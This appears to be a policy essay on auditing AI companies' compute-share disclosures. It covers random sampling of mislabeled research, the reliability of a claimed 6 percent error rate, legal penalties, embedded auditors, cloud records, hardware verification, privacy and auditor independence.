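If the log accounts for 310 million hours, 2.5 million remain unexplained. That is less than 1 percent of the total, but about 100 times the size of the researcher's job.

The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random so that a project with twice the compute is twice as likely to appear. Non-capability research uses 4 percent of the compute in this example, so the detector test has about a 5 percent chance of being chosen. If it is, the auditor could compare its log entry with the code and data and ask the researcher what the test was for.

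### Telling customers from safety research

Serving customers leaves evidence outside the company. Customers send requests from their accounts and usually pay for the answers, so an auditor can compare the log with bills and revenue. The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to verify the customer share if the penalties were harsh enough. The auditor would still have to check whether any of the output came back to the company as training data.

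A safety experiment and a capability experiment can use the same model, chips and much of the same code. They differ in what the researchers hope to learn and what the company does with the result, and a computing bill shows neither. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates the feasibility of measuring compute use as moderate to high, because companies probably already track their compute closely. It says the main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories.

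Dean and Larsen count any work with a capability benefit as capability research, so reviewers do not have to judge which benefit of a mixed project is larger. A company under a cap gains nothing by overstating its capability research, so the auditor can concentrate on work the company has put in other categories.

Under Anthropic's looser rule, work that mainly served safety could presumably count as safety even if it also had a small capability benefit. Anthropic's 6 percent would therefore probably be lower under Dean and Larsen's rule.

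### What a random sample can find

Suppose a fraction q of the compute labelled non-capability research has the wrong label. The chance that at least one of 30 random draws lands on it is

1 − (1 − q)³⁰.

| Compute with the wrong label | Chance that one report's sample includes some | Chance over 26 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 26 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 5 percent | 79 percent | Almost certain |
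| 10 percent | 96 percent | Almost certain |

Repeated sampling is very effective if the auditor recognises wrong labels on sight. If the auditor recognised only one in ten of them, the chance of catching the 1 percent case within a year would fall to 54 percent.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that random sampling works well against people who want to cheat undetected, because the auditor needs to catch them only once. If the chance of detection is 26 percent, deterring a company requires that it lose almost four times as much by getting caught as it hopes to gain by cheating.

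If all 30 sampled projects are correctly labelled, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than about 10 percent of the compute in that category has the wrong label. The category is 4 percent of the company's compute, so 10 percent of it is 0.4 percent of the total. Larger errors are more likely to come from other categories or from compute missing from the accounts, neither of which this sample covers.

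### The claim of 6 percent error

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They worry most about mislabeled capability research and work done on outside compute. Both can happen without deliberate deception, since employees under pressure to meet a target may interpret the categories generously. Some employees could also hide work from their own managers. Dean and Larsen want companies to state that they are not doing these things, and expect executives who had to sign such a statement to check more carefully.

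They argue that additional auditing measures could hold error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure. This is their own estimate, and there appears to be no independent test of it. They published the proposal quickly and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

A trial would be fairly easy to design. A company could plant known errors in a set of accounts before giving them to an auditor, much as DARPA planted flaws in software.

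How much a 6 percent error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company reporting 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. With compute quadrupling every year, the delay from the November cap would shrink from 13 months to 10. Under the August floors, a reported 5 percent could be 11 percent, and the delay would shrink from 22 months to 16. If the error is instead 6 percent of the capability share itself, 15 percent becomes 15.9 percent and the cap's delay shrinks by only about two weeks.

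### Liability for a false report

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting the disclosure in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Even if cheating were always detected, the fine alone would deter only cheating worth less than $1 million, although a scandal could cost a company much more.

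They therefore want to move the disclosure into financial reports, or put it under a regulation with stronger penalties, as soon as possible. Companies that sell stock to the public may not mislead investors about important facts. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) reports that the enforcement director of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), America's financial regulator, said in October that the agency was monitoring AI companies' disclosures. In 2024 two investment advisers paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. But securities law protects investors, and a company could argue that a few percentage points of computing power for safety research made no difference to them. A law written for compute shares would avoid that argument.

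### Auditors, cloud records and hardware

An auditor can work inside the company, use records from its cloud provider, or rely on equipment in the data centre.

| Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded auditors | Could begin soon | High, because they see projects, code and plans | May not find compute the company leaves out |
| Cloud-provider records | Providers already keep many of them | Low, if they contain only totals | Do not reveal the purpose of the work |
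| Hardware-based checks | Limited use now, with fuller systems still in research | Potentially low for data, but they need new equipment or secure chips | Cannot easily tell safety research from capability research |

Of the three, only embedded auditors can readily judge what a project is for. The AI Futures Project compares the access they would need with the access METR has had at Anthropic, which is similar to an employee's. It thinks government-backed auditors of this kind should be enough to check compliance with rules within the United States.

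Cloud records are better for checking the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report twice a year how many operations each customer used, based on allocation logs, bills and usage data. The proposal is meant for export controls, but the same records could show whether OpenAI or Anthropic had left rented chips out of its accounts. They are less useful for Google DeepMind, whose cloud provider is its parent company.

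Software can also use such records to guess what kind of work a customer is doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this works when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

Stronger proof requires hardware because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, even an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Some recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which can back up claims about data without revealing it. This method works today at a limited scale for less sensitive work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more ambitious design, in which devices record a cluster's network traffic and an isolated computer analyses it, releasing only a report in an agreed format.

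David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that these systems are not ready to deploy, though he says he is not an expert. They also check less than verifying a compute share would require. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving that a set of chips is doing only inference, not training. That would help to verify a customer floor, but safety researchers also train models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to show that a cluster ran no undeclared work. It does not cover undeclared clusters or whether the declared work followed the rules.

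For an American rule, the most practical combination is probably embedded auditors to check the labels and cloud records to check the total. Hardware would matter more in an agreement with China, where a government could help its companies cheat and neither side would readily let in the other's auditors.

### Customer privacy and trade secrets

Under Dean and Larsen's method, companies would not log transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid keeping conversations. For these customers, the auditor would see the account, the model and the amount of text, which is enough to measure the compute but may not show what it was for. Lu (2025) warns in *Compute Monitoring* that compelling access to encrypted user data raises constitutional problems over both unreasonable searches and free speech. The AI Futures Project suggests letting AI systems review sensitive records, since people can wipe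 an AI's memory after the audit.

An auditor who knows what each large experiment is for also knows much of the company's research strategy, which the company has reason to keep secret. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a similar conflict in arms control. On-site inspections could help verify a ban on nuclear tests, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. But inspections also created opportunities for spying. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

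The conflict is easier to manage within one country, where auditors already read confidential contracts. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) describes how the accounting firm EY examined whether a data-centre venture in Louisiana belonged on Meta's balance sheet. The answer depended on agreements that EY reviewed but investors could not read. EY published an account of the judgement involved, but left out details that outsiders would have needed to judge for themselves. A compute auditor would have to decide similar questions about whose chips to count, and could report the answer without publishing the contracts.

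### Cost and independence

Cost is the weakest objection for a large developer. A team of 50 auditors at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, about 0.05 percent of what Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026. Building the log would also take engineers' time, but companies need much of the same information to plan and pay for their chips. The burden would be heavier for a small developer. A paper co-written by Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors, according to a Broadband Breakfast profile of her (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

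Keeping auditors independent is a harder problem. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators are small non-profits, and that nobody has settled who should fund them or how much access they should get. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could certify independent auditors, as it does the bodies that accredit colleges, or create an agency to do the audits, though that might require an act of Congress.

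Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an audit that relies on interviews needs clear legal protection for the employees interviewed.

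Compute audits have an advantage over most other checks on AI because, as models improve, it is much easier to keep counting chip-hours than to keep evaluating the models. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Classifying the work will get harder, though, if AI agents do more of it. Even an accurate count does not force a company to change anything. Bogen argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them up. For a compute share, the most important of those tools would be a penalty for missing it, which no American law yet imposes.
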